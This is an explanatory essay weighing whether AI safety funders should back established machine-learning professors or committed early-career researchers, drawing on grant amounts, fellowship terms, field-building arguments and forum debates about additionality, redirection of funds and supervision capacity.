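# Funding established machine-learning professors or committed early-career researchers in AI safety

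## What funders are choosing between

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including systems that do not do what their operators intend. Companies and independent non-profits do a good deal of it, and since 2015 a small group of philanthropic funders, joined later by some governments, has paid universities to do more. These funders can support established professors, meaning tenured or otherwise senior academics who made their reputations in mainstream machine learning or AI before receiving any safety grant. Such professors have standing, a working laboratory and able students, but they also have existing research plans and may spend the money on those. Funders can instead support early-career researchers who have already decided to work on safety, including doctoral students, postdocs, new professors and independent researchers without a long record.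 These researchers are less likely to move to other subjects, but they have less influence on colleagues, need training, and may not have a secure post in three years.

### How a grant turns into research

A university research grant normally goes to a project led by a professor. The university administers the account and keeps a share for buildings and administration, which funders call indirect costs. Most of the rest pays people. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave as Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, said that academic grants often cover part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students. (Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the area, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.) The professor chooses the students, agrees on topics with them and judges when the work is good enough, while the students do most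 of the daily research. The research a grant supports therefore depends on the professor's judgement about what is worth two years of a student's time.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years to Stanford University for Percy Liang, a machine-learning professor, and three graduate students, or between $320,000 and $350,000 a year. That year it estimated that one graduate student cost more than $60,000 annually. By that estimate, the three students accounted for at least $180,000 a year, leaving less than $170,000 for Liang's own time and any other expenses, such as computing and indirect costs. The funder's stated aims were to develop younger researchers, make technical progress and establish AI safety as a field. Only the second concerns research results, so a grant of this sort can do badly on papers and still succeed by the funder's own aims, provided the students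 keep working on AI safety.

With a fellowship, by contrast, the money belongs to the student. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, offers a doctoral fellowship that pays five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. A student with this funding costs the supervisor little, and so probably gets more say over the topic. But the student still has to win a place on a doctoral programme and find a professor willing to supervise. Applicants for the institute's fellowship for postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after the doctorate) also need a mentor, typically a professor, who promises support in writing, according to Harvard University's listing for applicants, *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. That scheme is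 now closed to submissions. Its deadline was 5 January 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*.

Not every fellowship makes a student independent of their supervisor, though. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems behave towards one another. According to its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, the fellowship provides $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, but no tuition or living stipend. If the supervisor's own grant covers the fellow's living costs, the supervisor keeps most of the control over the fellow's research.

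New professors fall between the two arrangements. They hold grants and hire students, but they start with an empty laboratory that universities expect them to fill quickly. Start-up packages therefore pay for their first hires and equipment. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered these packages both to new faculty and to people still looking for a faculty job.

A doctorate takes around five years, and a professor who cannot count on next year's money hesitates to take on a student. When the Future of Life Institute ran the first grant programme for AI safety in 2015, it had to issue its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), a review of that programme by one of its backers, concluded from grantees' comments that multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan hires and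 get them approved by university administrators. Many of the 2015 projects also ran on about $60,000 a year, which the reviewers were surprised to find was less than the cost of one graduate student.

### What the funder cannot see

A funder can read a professor's proposal, annual reports and papers, but neither it nor anyone else can see what the professor would have done without the money. Accounts help less than they seem to, because a professor with several grants can charge a student to the safety grant and spend the money this frees on something else. Many safety questions are also close to ordinary machine-learning questions. For example, whether a system stays reliable in circumstances unlike its training is both a worry about advanced AI and a standard topic in machine learning, so a paper on it can honestly be described as both.

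Open Philanthropy dealt with this problem through what Dewey called relationship-based grants. Because its interests were a little unusual and hard to convey, he said, it spent time with professors and students to find out which projects suited both sides. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* records that Liang received $25,000 before the large Stanford award so that he could give significant time to the funder's inquiries. That is about 2 per cent of the later grant, not counting the funder's own staff time. With this money, a funder can learn about a professor's plans at the outset, but much less about what happens in year three.

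The funder did not want tight control either. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an essay on the funder's strategy, Berger and Oehlsen say that in the early years it meant to give grantees "substantial flexibility" and saw their disagreements with one another as an advantage. The policy is reasonable for a young field in which nobody knew which approach would work, but it also makes a grantee who has found a better approach harder to tell from one who never started the work.

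Five terms help distinguish the possible outcomes. *Redirection* is using safety money for related work that the researcher already wanted to do. Suppose a professor studies how image-recognition systems cope with fog and snow. She wins a grant to study the reliability of advanced AI and hires a student to write the next fog paper, which she had already planned. The paper may be good, and even useful for safety, but the grant did not change its subject. *Relabelling* is describing existing work in a funder's vocabulary without changing the work. The same professor would be relabelling if she added an opening paragraph about the dangers of advanced AI to a finished fog paper. Relabelling always misleads the funder, whereas redirection can be open if the funder knows about the fog papers and is content to pay for them.

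Open Philanthropy put $1,186,000 into the 2015 programme. A year and a half after the 37 projects began, it reported being somewhat more worried than before about proposals that "nominally address" safety while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. Its reviewers named no projects and gave no count, so this is an informed impression, not a measurement. Funders have since added safeguards to their rules. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, asked in its 2026 call whether a proposal engages with "the intention behind" its research questions. For its largest grants, it gave priority to projects that are demonstrably a primary focus for the lead investigator. A clever applicant can word a proposal to pass the first test, but it is harder to present a side project as one's main work, because colleagues know and publication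 lists show what a researcher works on.

*Additionality* is the increase in the share of a researcher's time spent on the intended problem because of a grant. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $500,000 over four years for teaching, course development and research by two doctoral students of Elad Hazan, so that they could explore moving from optimization algorithms to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. If a student in that position would spend none of her time on alignment without the grant and 60 per cent with it, the additionality is 0.6. If another student, already committed to alignment, would spend 80 per cent of her time on it while supported by a teaching stipend and 100 per cent with a fellowship, the additionality is 0.2. The measure doesn't account for how well anyone uses the time.

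Commitment can therefore also count against a recipient. Open Philanthropy judged that eight of the 2015 grants had gone to people or organisations within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway. Fellowship funders can try to screen for this. According to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, students already on a doctoral programme could apply to the Future of Life Institute only if they "would not otherwise have funding" for the subject. Where no other money exists, funding a committed student may make a very large difference, since the student would otherwise write a different thesis or take a different job.

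*Legitimacy* is the acceptance of a research topic as serious by the academics who hire researchers, review work and admit students. It can affect, for instance, whether an admissions committee sees "AI safety" on a doctoral application as an academic field or a personal enthusiasm. The reviewers of the 2015 programme listed greater legitimacy among its likely benefits but could not say how great the gain was. They also reported the Future of Life Institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Those figures indicate how many researchers came across the subject, but not whether hiring committees thought better of it.

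*Supervision capacity* is the number of new researchers that people competent in AI safety can train at one time. If five professors know the subject and each can take two more students, the capacity is ten. A funder who awards twenty fellowships then leaves ten students with supervisors who are learning the subject alongside them. Dewey called the general difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem. A field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where the two can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. In 2017 he thought a fellowship for doctoral students would help, and his employer opened one the following year.

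### Four kinds of recipient

The choice is usually framed as established professors against committed early-career researchers, but this combines seniority with commitment. Seniority depends on position and track record. Commitment is the intention to work on AI safety whether or not a given grant arrives. Past choices are better evidence of commitment than statements, because every applicant for safety funding has a reason to claim an interest in safety. Seniority and commitment vary independently, so there are four kinds of recipient, since both senior and early-career researchers can be committed or not.

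Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor at Berkeley, was senior and already committed to safety. He had publicly argued for work on controlling advanced AI before Open Philanthropy funded his Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yoshua Bengio, who had made his name in deep learning, was senior but newly interested in safety when the same funder made a large grant in 2017 to him and his colleagues at Mila, the Montreal AI institute. Jacob Steinhardt was a new professor already committed to safety. He had organised a workshop on reliable machine learning in 2016 and advised Open Philanthropy on safety before he joined the Berkeley faculty. The students in the 2018 class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship come closest to being chosen mainly for research ability. Open Philanthropy picked seven from more than 180 applicants for their academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, though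 it also asked for an interest in making AI's long-term effects central to their research.

People move between these categories, which makes them hard to judge on the day of the award. Berger and Oehlsen name Bengio among the prominent researchers who have turned their work towards safety. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit trying to build an AI system to monitor other AI systems. In September 2026 it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It would be rash to credit LawZero to a grant made eight years before it began. But anyone who had classed Bengio in 2017 as a deep-learning researcher with a passing interest in safety would have misjudged his work over the next decade. A funder choosing today can also underestimate a researcher's future commitment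 to safety, or overestimate it.

### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving, which began this work in 2015, has the longest record of funding both established professors and early-career researchers. The Future of Life Institute ran the 2015 programme and began funding fellowships in 2021. Schmidt Sciences funds university projects, mostly through open calls, and the Cooperative AI Foundation supports a narrower set of topics. Government bodies such as the US National Science Foundation usually fund themes that only partly overlap with AI safety.

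The seven fellowships of 2018 cost about $1,245,000, or some $178,000 per student. Coefficient Giving's grants for training and field-building, open to individuals and organisations, average around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Capacity building to address risks from transformative AI*. Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which Schmidt Sciences manages jointly with another funder, has one tier up to $300,000 and another up to $1 million, for one or two years. Schmidt Sciences' own 2026 call offered up to $1 million in its lower tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in its upper tier, over one to three years, and capped indirect costs at 10 per cent. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and it invited both experts and researchers who had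 "barely thought" about the call's topics.

A centre costs even more. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes an institute for trustworthy AI, led by the University of Maryland and spread over four universities, that runs on $20 million from the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It awards some of this as seed grants of $40,000 to $160,000. Its latest projects include public trust in AI and a certificate for public-health workers, so not all of the $20 million is AI safety money.

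The amounts may soon grow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This modelled projection covers giving to every cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Even a small part of it would be large compared with the grants above, but supervision capacity would grow more slowly because supervisors take years to train.

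## The case for funding established professors

Open Philanthropy turned to professors because it believed that the people it needed already worked in universities. In his 2017 talk, Dewey described two fields he hoped to build. One dealt with strategy, meaning what governments and companies should do as AI becomes far more powerful. He said Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how to build that field, since no academic discipline seemed to have people with the right mix of skills. He was much more confident about the other field, which dealt with misalignment, because he thought academic AI and machine learning already had people with the necessary skills, so philanthropic money could make a direct difference.

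He also wanted to build a field, not just fund some good projects, because he thought transformative AI was much more likely to go well if specialists had already worked on its risks for years and criticised one another's work than if it arrived before many people had spent their careers on them. By transformative AI he meant AI with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. A funder can't rerun history to learn which projects helped, but it can measure whether a field is growing. His chicken-and-egg problem, in which professors, students and workshops each depend on the others, gives a funder who wants to grow the field good reason to begin with professors. An established professor already has students, and professors and students organise most of the workshops at machine-learning conferences, where the discipline publishes its results.

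Some early evidence was encouraging. Open Philanthropy held a workshop where it asked grantees and potential grantees to give talks on alignment, and Dewey reported that people "quickly jumped on board". He said they were exploring ideas close to their earlier work, but from an angle nearer to what alignment might require. He had also found it easier than expected to agree with AI researchers on what was worth studying. However, everyone at the workshop either had Open Philanthropy's money or might want it, and a professor who planned to redirect the grant would probably also describe their work as closer to alignment.

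One objection is that academic fields take decades to grow. In 2017 Dewey put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10 per cent, and he wanted his grants to be useful if it came that early. He replied that doctoral students already have many of the necessary skills, so getting them started at once is among the best ways to have experts ready soon. This argument is about students, but it supported grants to professors in 2017 because Open Philanthropy then reached students mainly through their supervisors.

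The argument assumes that AI safety mainly lacks technical skill. If so, a grant and some conversation can turn a good machine-learning researcher into a good safety researcher. If the field mainly lacks judgement about which problems matter, some academic machine-learning researchers could acquire it, but that takes longer and may not happen.

### A few researchers may produce most of the progress

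Top performers are often considerably more productive than their peers, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The guide calls such talent "heavy-tailed" and uses the point to encourage people to recruit for the field. Defenders of grants to professors can build on this to argue that if a few researchers produce most of the progress, their records show who they are, and their ability carries over to safety, then a small share of their time may be worth more than several whole careers.

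Citations in machine learning are concentrated among a few researchers. About 26,000 researchers published at least one first-author paper at a leading AI conference between 2016 and 2020. The top 1 per cent of them received 35.5 per cent of the citations to those papers, and the top 0.1 per cent received 13.6 per cent. If progress on safety were just as uneven, the best researcher in a group of 100 would account for 35.5 per cent of it and each of the others for about 0.65 per cent. The best researcher would contribute as much as about 54 of the others, and a grant that moved a tenth of that person's time to safety would produce about as much progress as five of the others working full time.

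That result depends heavily on how much of the advantage carries over to a new subject. If only a tenth does, the same tenth of the star's time is worth about half of one ordinary full-time researcher. When deep learning displaced older methods, many leaders in those methods did not become leaders in deep learning, because skill in mathematics and statistics counted for less than a feel for experiments. Some did adapt, including the computer-vision professors Jitendra Malik and Trevor Darrell. Moving from one part of deep learning to safety research on deep learning is a smaller change than theirs, so a tenth is probably too pessimistic for many professors, though nobody has measured the real figure.

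Past success also predicts later success imperfectly, even within one subject. Among researchers who led their first paper at one of these conferences in 2015, citations to their papers from 2016 and 2017 correlated at 0.55 with citations to their papers from 2018 to 2020, on a logarithmic scale, so the earlier citations account for about 30 per cent of the variation in the later ones. Part of that correlation reflects advantage, because a well-received paper brings better collaborators, more computing and stronger students, which make the next paper easier.

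These figures are also hard to apply to professors, because the first author of a machine-learning paper usually did most of the work and is often a student, while the professor is listed last. The citation counts show that ability is concentrated among people who lead projects, many of whom are not professors. The case for funding professors must therefore assume that the best laboratories attract the best students. This is plausible, since Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI, for example, admits about 1 or 2 per cent of applicants. But then the funder is paying more for a professor's ability to attract and choose talented people than for the professor's own research.

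Senior researchers can also use that judgement without receiving the money themselves. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research and runs events for the field, has a programme for academics and independent researchers, funded with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*, FAR.AI could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record because it had limited capacity to evaluate applicants, though it planned open calls. If experts can recognise talent this reliably, a funder can back the people they nominate.

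### Laboratories outlast grants

A grant lasts three or four years, but a tenured professor may stay for another twenty, admitting students and voting on whom the department hires. Students tend to work on what their supervisor works on. If a grant leads a professor to make safety one of the laboratory's subjects, later students will take it up after the money has run out, and some of them will become professors with students of their own. If a laboratory admits two students a year for twenty years after a grant ends, and only one in ten works on safety because of the grant, that makes four people, more than the three doctoral students Open Philanthropy's Stanford grant supported directly.

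The argument is stronger in a field whose methods become outdated so quickly. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have devised a technique that applies to today's neural networks. But a professor who trained students in the subject then would probably have had former students in faculty jobs by the early 2020s, ready to take on more students when interest grew. On this view, trained people and the places that train them stay useful after particular results become outdated.

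In *The role of academia in AI Safety* (2022), a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, PabloAMC also gave mentoring as one reason to make AI safety a respected academic field. The movement had until then relied a good deal on independent researchers and small research organisations. PabloAMC thought independent work should be the exception, because few people now make important scientific contributions without the long training that academia offers, and suggested that a shortage of experienced mentors might be the main thing holding the field back. Established professors are experienced mentors, although their experience is in machine learning generally.

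The argument is weakest in assuming that the laboratory will keep working on safety after the grant ends. Students follow their supervisor's interests partly because those are what the supervisor has grants for. A safety grant therefore draws students towards safety while it lasts, but later students will move to whatever is funded next. In the United States the next funder is usually a government agency, and some agencies attach tight conditions to their money. The laboratory will continue its safety work only if the professor has come to care about safety, another funder takes over, or the laboratory can pay for the work out of unrestricted money. Otherwise the grant still pays for its own students' work but leaves no safety laboratory behind.

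The value of lasting institutions also does not justify giving money to a university in general. One commenter on PabloAMC's post distinguished between funding a particular project led by, say, Stuart Russell or Jacob Steinhardt and endowing a professorship in the safety of highly capable AI. The commenter wrote that a funder can judge the project on its merits, while an endowed chair would probably pay for whatever the university's professors were going to do anyway, with the right words added to press releases. This is a prediction, and the commenter gave no example of a chair that had gone wrong. But it suggests that funders have the least control over the most permanent form of support, so permanence is a better argument for funding a known individual than for endowing a post that a university will fill.

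### A respected name makes the topic safer to choose

A doctoral student picks a topic about five years before a hiring committee judges it. As late as 2022, many machine-learning researchers didn't take talk of human-level AI seriously, and the words "safety" and "alignment" could hurt a young researcher's reputation, so students had reason to choose other topics. When an established professor takes up safety, the student no longer has to defend the choice alone, and a committee that doesn't know the topic will at least know who supervised the thesis. If enough students think this way, one grant to a well-known professor brings people into the field whom the funder never pays.

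PabloAMC made a similar point about the public, conceding that academia is slow, bureaucratic and centred on ego but arguing that it is how the world tells "knowledge from quackery". PabloAMC also advised saying less about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Some listeners feel bullied by arguments that multiply a small probability by an enormous loss, and the case for making AI do what people want does not depend on such arguments.

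FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops apply the same idea to people who already have reputations. In *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, FAR.AI says the workshops bring together "top machine learning researchers" from industry, academia and government to debate the risks of advanced AI and possible remedies. Researchers from leading AI companies and universities organised the first one in San Francisco in February 2023. According to FAR.AI's *Past Events*, attendees included 80 of the world's leading machine-learning researchers. The second took place in New Orleans that December, just before NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which made it easier for busy professors already going to NeurIPS to attend.

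The organisers kept to that plan in Singapore in April 2025, meeting the day before another major conference. More than 150 researchers attended, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), and Yoshua Bengio gave the opening talk, warning that without serious safety work people might be risking their children's future. Other professors will find that warning harder to dismiss from a founder of deep learning than from a stranger. In the same month, Open Philanthropy recommended $6,650,000 over two years for FAR.AI's events, outreach and related programmes, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025). Per year, that is about ten times as much as the Stanford grant, although it also covers work on AI governance.

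Attendance shows that senior people will spend a day or two on the subject, but not that they or their students then work on it. The argument also weakens as more professors take up safety, because the first well-known professor to work on a doubtful topic changes what students think of it far more than the twentieth does. A funder who relied on this argument in 2017 would therefore need to check each year afterwards whether students still avoid safety for fear of harming their careers.

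Which topic becomes respectable also matters. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has explained that he and three colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Some of its problems, such as making systems resist inputs designed to fool them, were already familiar in machine learning. This is a sensible way to interest professors, but a student who enters through such a paper may learn the problem without the reason for choosing it, and may later follow it into work that has little to do with severe harm. So a professor's reputation serves the funder's purpose only if someone keeps explaining that purpose to the students.

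### Outsiders bring methods that the safety community lacks

Funding established professors could also address some weaknesses in current safety research. Many safety researchers train, find funding and publish within a small world separate from universities, which Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes as a "parallel universe for knowledge creation". This is partly because they feel short of time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told the magazine that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. But researchers who work separately can miss methods that others have already worked out, and they face less criticism from people who do not share their assumptions. Established professors know those methods and have spent years answering anonymous reviewers, so paying them to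 work on safety should improve the research, even if they never become as worried as the people already in the field.

PabloAMC accepted that the volunteers who first warned about the problem may not be the right people to solve it if that takes expertise in machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards).

Commenters on the post tested the claim on interpretability, the study of why AI systems produce the outputs they do. PabloAMC credited universities with most of the important advances, including SHAP and LIME, two techniques for estimating how much each feature of an input contributed to a system's prediction. Another commenter pointed to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. A disproportionate share of the progress there had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at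 the companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Both commenters were right about their examples. Academics had developed general tools for many kinds of model, while the work closest to safety researchers' concerns had developed elsewhere. This suggests that outside methods are more useful for some safety problems than for others, so a funder would have to ask which method a professor would bring and to which problem.

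A more basic disagreement was whether existing methods can help at all. One commenter expected highly capable AI to be quite unlike the machine-learning systems of 2022, and therefore thought that work on aligning existing systems would not help much and that the field needed a handful of exceptional thinkers more than many good researchers. PabloAMC replied that, if so, interpretability research and the work of Russell's centre on learning human values would also be useless, and that deep learning was the only visible route to highly capable AI. Four years later, the most capable systems are still neural networks, which favours PabloAMC's side, but methods that work on these systems may not work on much more capable ones.

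In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had seen "many researchers switch into safety research and produce impactful work". It had funded much of this work, so it was well placed to notice. But a call for proposals is also meant to attract applicants, and people who switched and achieved little are easy to overlook. The statement also doesn't distinguish professors from students.

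### Who states the problems and who solves them

One reply to PabloAMC's post used these ideas to propose a division of labour. The writer thought that the community around effective altruism and LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, was relatively good at stating the right problem and making grants, while academics were relatively good at solving well-defined problems. The writer therefore wanted the community to concentrate on research agendas, benchmarks and problem statements, and leave practical solutions to academic machine learning. In the writer's analogy, the community should create the ImageNet Challenge of AI alignment and plan to leave its AlexNet to academics. The ImageNet Challenge was an annual contest to classify images from a large labelled collection, which gave researchers a common measure of progress. AlexNet, a neural network built at the University of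 Toronto, won in 2012 by a wide margin and persuaded much of the discipline to adopt deep learning.

Funding established professors is attractive because their motives matter less. If the community has defined the problem well, a professor who solves it to get a publication has still solved it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is an early attempt to define the problem. In a comment, one co-author pointed PabloAMC's readers to the paper's several dozen project ideas, but acknowledged that some were much easier to work on than others, saying, for instance, that honest AI was more concrete than value clarification, which asks what AI systems ought to value.

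The scheme assumes that someone can state a safety problem precisely before anyone has solved it. One commenter doubted this, arguing that in a field without agreed methods, whoever finds a useful simplification may already have done the hardest part, and that progress tends to come from one person or a close group, not from many people working through a list. Another expected publishing pressure to push academics towards subproblems they could finish quickly instead of the central difficulties. PabloAMC replied that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, and that even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its theoretical approach, sometimes did so. By March 2026 more of the field seemed to be working this way. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a programme moving from open-ended questions towards concrete problems, such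 as safety standards that outsiders can audit and tests of AI systems that hold up when someone tries to defeat them. The host wrote this account of its own event, which drew more than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts. Both examples concern checking AI systems, which is easier to define than giving them the right goals.

The ImageNet comparison doesn't quite fit the proposal, because academics created the photograph collection as well as the winning network. Professors may be good at stating problems too, and the argument from outside methods gives a reason to want their help with it. The comparison also raises a doubt about where the money should go, because research groups entered the ImageNet contest to build their reputations and no philanthropist had to pay them to enter. If a well-made safety benchmark would attract professors in the same way, a funder could pay for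 the benchmark and support professors directly only when the work was too slow or too expensive for their ordinary grants.

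## The case for funding committed early-career researchers

A benchmark can attract professors to a safety problem only after someone has defined the problem, and much of AI safety doesn't have defined problems yet. Researchers in those areas must keep deciding which question to pursue and when to give one up. People who favour funding committed early-career researchers think these decisions matter more than a long publication record, and want the money to go to someone who will make the decisions with severe harm in mind.

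### Choosing the problem when nobody is checking

Suppose a student of the professor who studies fog finds, halfway through a project, that the method helps with foggy photographs but has no bearing on more capable systems. A student who mainly wants a good thesis will finish the paper, since a conference will probably accept it, but one who came to the subject out of worry about advanced AI has a reason to drop it. The funder won't learn about this from the annual report, which will describe competent work on reliability in either case, but it doesn't need to monitor the choice if the student shares its concern.

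Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship relied partly on this kind of trust. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, the 2018 fellows had "a broad mandate" to decide for themselves which research was most valuable and pursue it. The funder also planned one or two gatherings a year for them to discuss their work with each other and with like-minded researchers. Such a mandate makes sense only for people who care about the funder's problem, and it isn't clear how many of the fellows did. When a supporter of safety scholarships later cited the programme as a precedent, an Open Philanthropy staff member replied that most of the fellows were not early-career AI safety researchers.

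A smaller award from the same year is a closer example of this approach. Open Philanthropy recommended about $159,000 over two years for the tuition, living costs and travel of two AI researchers, or about $40,000 a year for each. The award was part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers", where "value-aligned" means sharing the funder's aims.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which grew out of effective altruism and makes mostly small grants on catastrophic risks, has gone further in backing people over plans. In *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which explains the Fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, Oliver Habryka, a Fund manager, wrote that he had mostly disagreed with the alignment researcher Alexander Turner's choice of direction. He nevertheless ranked the grants to Turner among the best the Fund had made in recent years,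 because Turner had done careful work and found more than Habryka expected. Habryka thought it more important to reward work that proves a funder partly wrong than work whose effects the funder is already sure of.

The Fund could also increase its grants as it learned more about Turner. It gave $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, then approved $220,000 for a full year in 2023. A funder can't easily do this with a professor who needs several years of funding before hiring a student. But by 2023 Habryka was judging Turner on a track record, so the case is better evidence for starting with small grants to individuals than for choosing them by their commitment.

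Paying a researcher directly also leaves less room to shift money between projects. Another of the Fund's managers, assessing a grant for a workshop run by the company Conjecture, noted that organisations tend to present their most fundable project and then spend the money this frees on something the funder likes less. Partly for that reason, the manager valued the grant at about a quarter of what it might otherwise have been worth. A professor with several grants can shift money in the same way, but a researcher living on a single stipend has little to divert except their own time.

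### Starting before habits form

In 2017 Dewey was "quite bullish" about paying students directly. He expected much of the best research to come from doctoral students, because they would have started thinking about the problems earlier in their careers and had more chance to explore different problems and approaches. Professors have much more to give up than a first-year student, since their equipment, grants and reputations are built around certain methods and a change of direction affects their students too.

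Dewey called the planned fellowship experimental, but Open Philanthropy reported that applications rose from more than 180 for the first class to more than 380 for the ten places in 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, the fellowship covered tuition and fees and provided a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research each year until the end of the fifth year of the doctorate. The funder later stopped taking applications and paused the programme. The applicant numbers show that students wanted the money, but judging whether early starters had better ideas would require looking at what the fellows went on to do.

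### Small grants and few other funders

Open Philanthropy's Stanford grant came to about $446,000 for each of its three students, compared with about $178,000 for each 2018 fellow, although the larger figure also covers some of Percy Liang's time and other costs. The comparison makes fellowships look cheaper than they are, because fellows also need a supervisor's time, which someone else pays for.

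Grants to individuals can be smaller still. In those sixteen months the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, or about $37,000 on average, so the Stanford grant would have covered 36 of them. Some of these grants went to organisations or to work on other risks, such as pandemics. Most were small because they were short. One researcher received $50,000 for six months of work on interpretability, or $100,000 a year, well above the roughly $60,000 that Open Philanthropy had estimated for a graduate student. An independent researcher may therefore cost a philanthropist more per year than a doctoral student does.

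The Fund's managers defended these rates by arguing that many recipients could get jobs in technology or finance, and that some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. Their rule of thumb was to offer about 70 per cent of the industry salary. Grants also don't include an office or health insurance, and Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40 per cent more to cover such costs. One of the Fund's stated purposes was to encourage thoughtful people to learn about catastrophic risks and perhaps change career, so it also paid for courses and months of reading, and gave one doctoral student $64,000 to free up time from teaching.

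Supporters of this approach add that these researchers have few other sources of funding. An established professor whom one funder refuses can usually apply to a government agency or a company, but someone between degrees with an unusual research idea often can't. The Fund's experience supports this. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to about 90 a month in early 2023, while the supply of money shrank. At the end of 2022 the Fund raised its standard to a level at which it would have refused 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year. By mid-2023 it had put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that met the new standard.

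Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the Fund's money in 2022, so a researcher who applied to both depended on one donor more than it seemed. Having so few independent donors makes an extra grant more valuable, but a young researcher's plans can also collapse when one of them changes its mind.

### Whether a scholarship buys freedom

While the Open Philanthropy fellowship was running, an anonymous writer proposed to other effective altruists that funders offer up to three more doctoral scholarships a year to students committed to AI safety. The writer argued that reading 100 applications a year would take little time compared with the work three extra researchers would do over five years. The writer preferred doctoral students to independent researchers because they need less supervision from the funder, produce work that academics respect and are more likely to stay in the field.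 Above all, the writer argued, students who bring their own money could negotiate for the best supervisor, the best university and the most freedom.

One commenter doubted the last point, on which much of the proposal rests. They argued that good doctoral candidates rarely lack funding, especially in the US, so a scholarship mostly replaces money the university would have spent. They added that even students with scholarships usually need to work on something that excites their supervisor, or they get less help, so they still choose among the same topics. The proposer answered that students could pick supervisors already interested in safety, such as Marcus Hutter or Jacob Steinhardt. That solves the problem of topics, but a student with such a supervisor needs independence less, so the scholarship helps mainly when the supervisor wants to take the student and can't afford to.

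Another worry was that students whom no department will fund may be weaker than the rest. The proposer suggested limiting the scheme to people admitted by one of the ten best universities. But these students are the most likely to have funding already, so a stricter rule on quality leaves fewer people who need the money. The proposer thought that even if half of the suitable students had good funding and adequate freedom, enough would remain for several scholarships a year, though nobody in the discussion had counted them. One commenter suggested checking whether anyone had asked an existing funder for exactly this and been turned down.

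Giving a student money can be useful even if the student already has funding. A commenter pointed out that extra money could buy a shorter commute or pay someone else to do time-consuming chores, which would leave more hours for research. The proposer also argued that interested students are among the best ways to interest a professor in a new topic. If so, a funder could influence an established laboratory by paying for a student, at a fraction of the cost of a grant to the professor. The proposer gave no example, but the idea is plausible because professors often learn a new area by supervising someone who has read more of it than they have.

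### Money free of academic standards

A more radical proposal would free students from the judgement of both their supervisors and the university. It arose from *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a report by staff of MATS, a programme that pairs junior safety researchers with experienced mentors. The report drew on 31 interviews with researchers, funders and leaders of organisations. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

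TsviBT, an alignment researcher, objected to this preference in the comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*. TsviBT compared most current safety work to searching under a streetlight, because people work where progress is easy to see, whether or not the answer lies there. Young people don't propose to spend three years on the hardest part of the problem because they know nobody will pay for it, and funders then see few people who want to. TsviBT wanted to break the circle by paying promising newcomers for about three years with little evaluation, even if the money had to come from existing research. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT claims no credentials beyond about a decade spent on the problem and some mentoring with "unknown success". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything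 a person can.)

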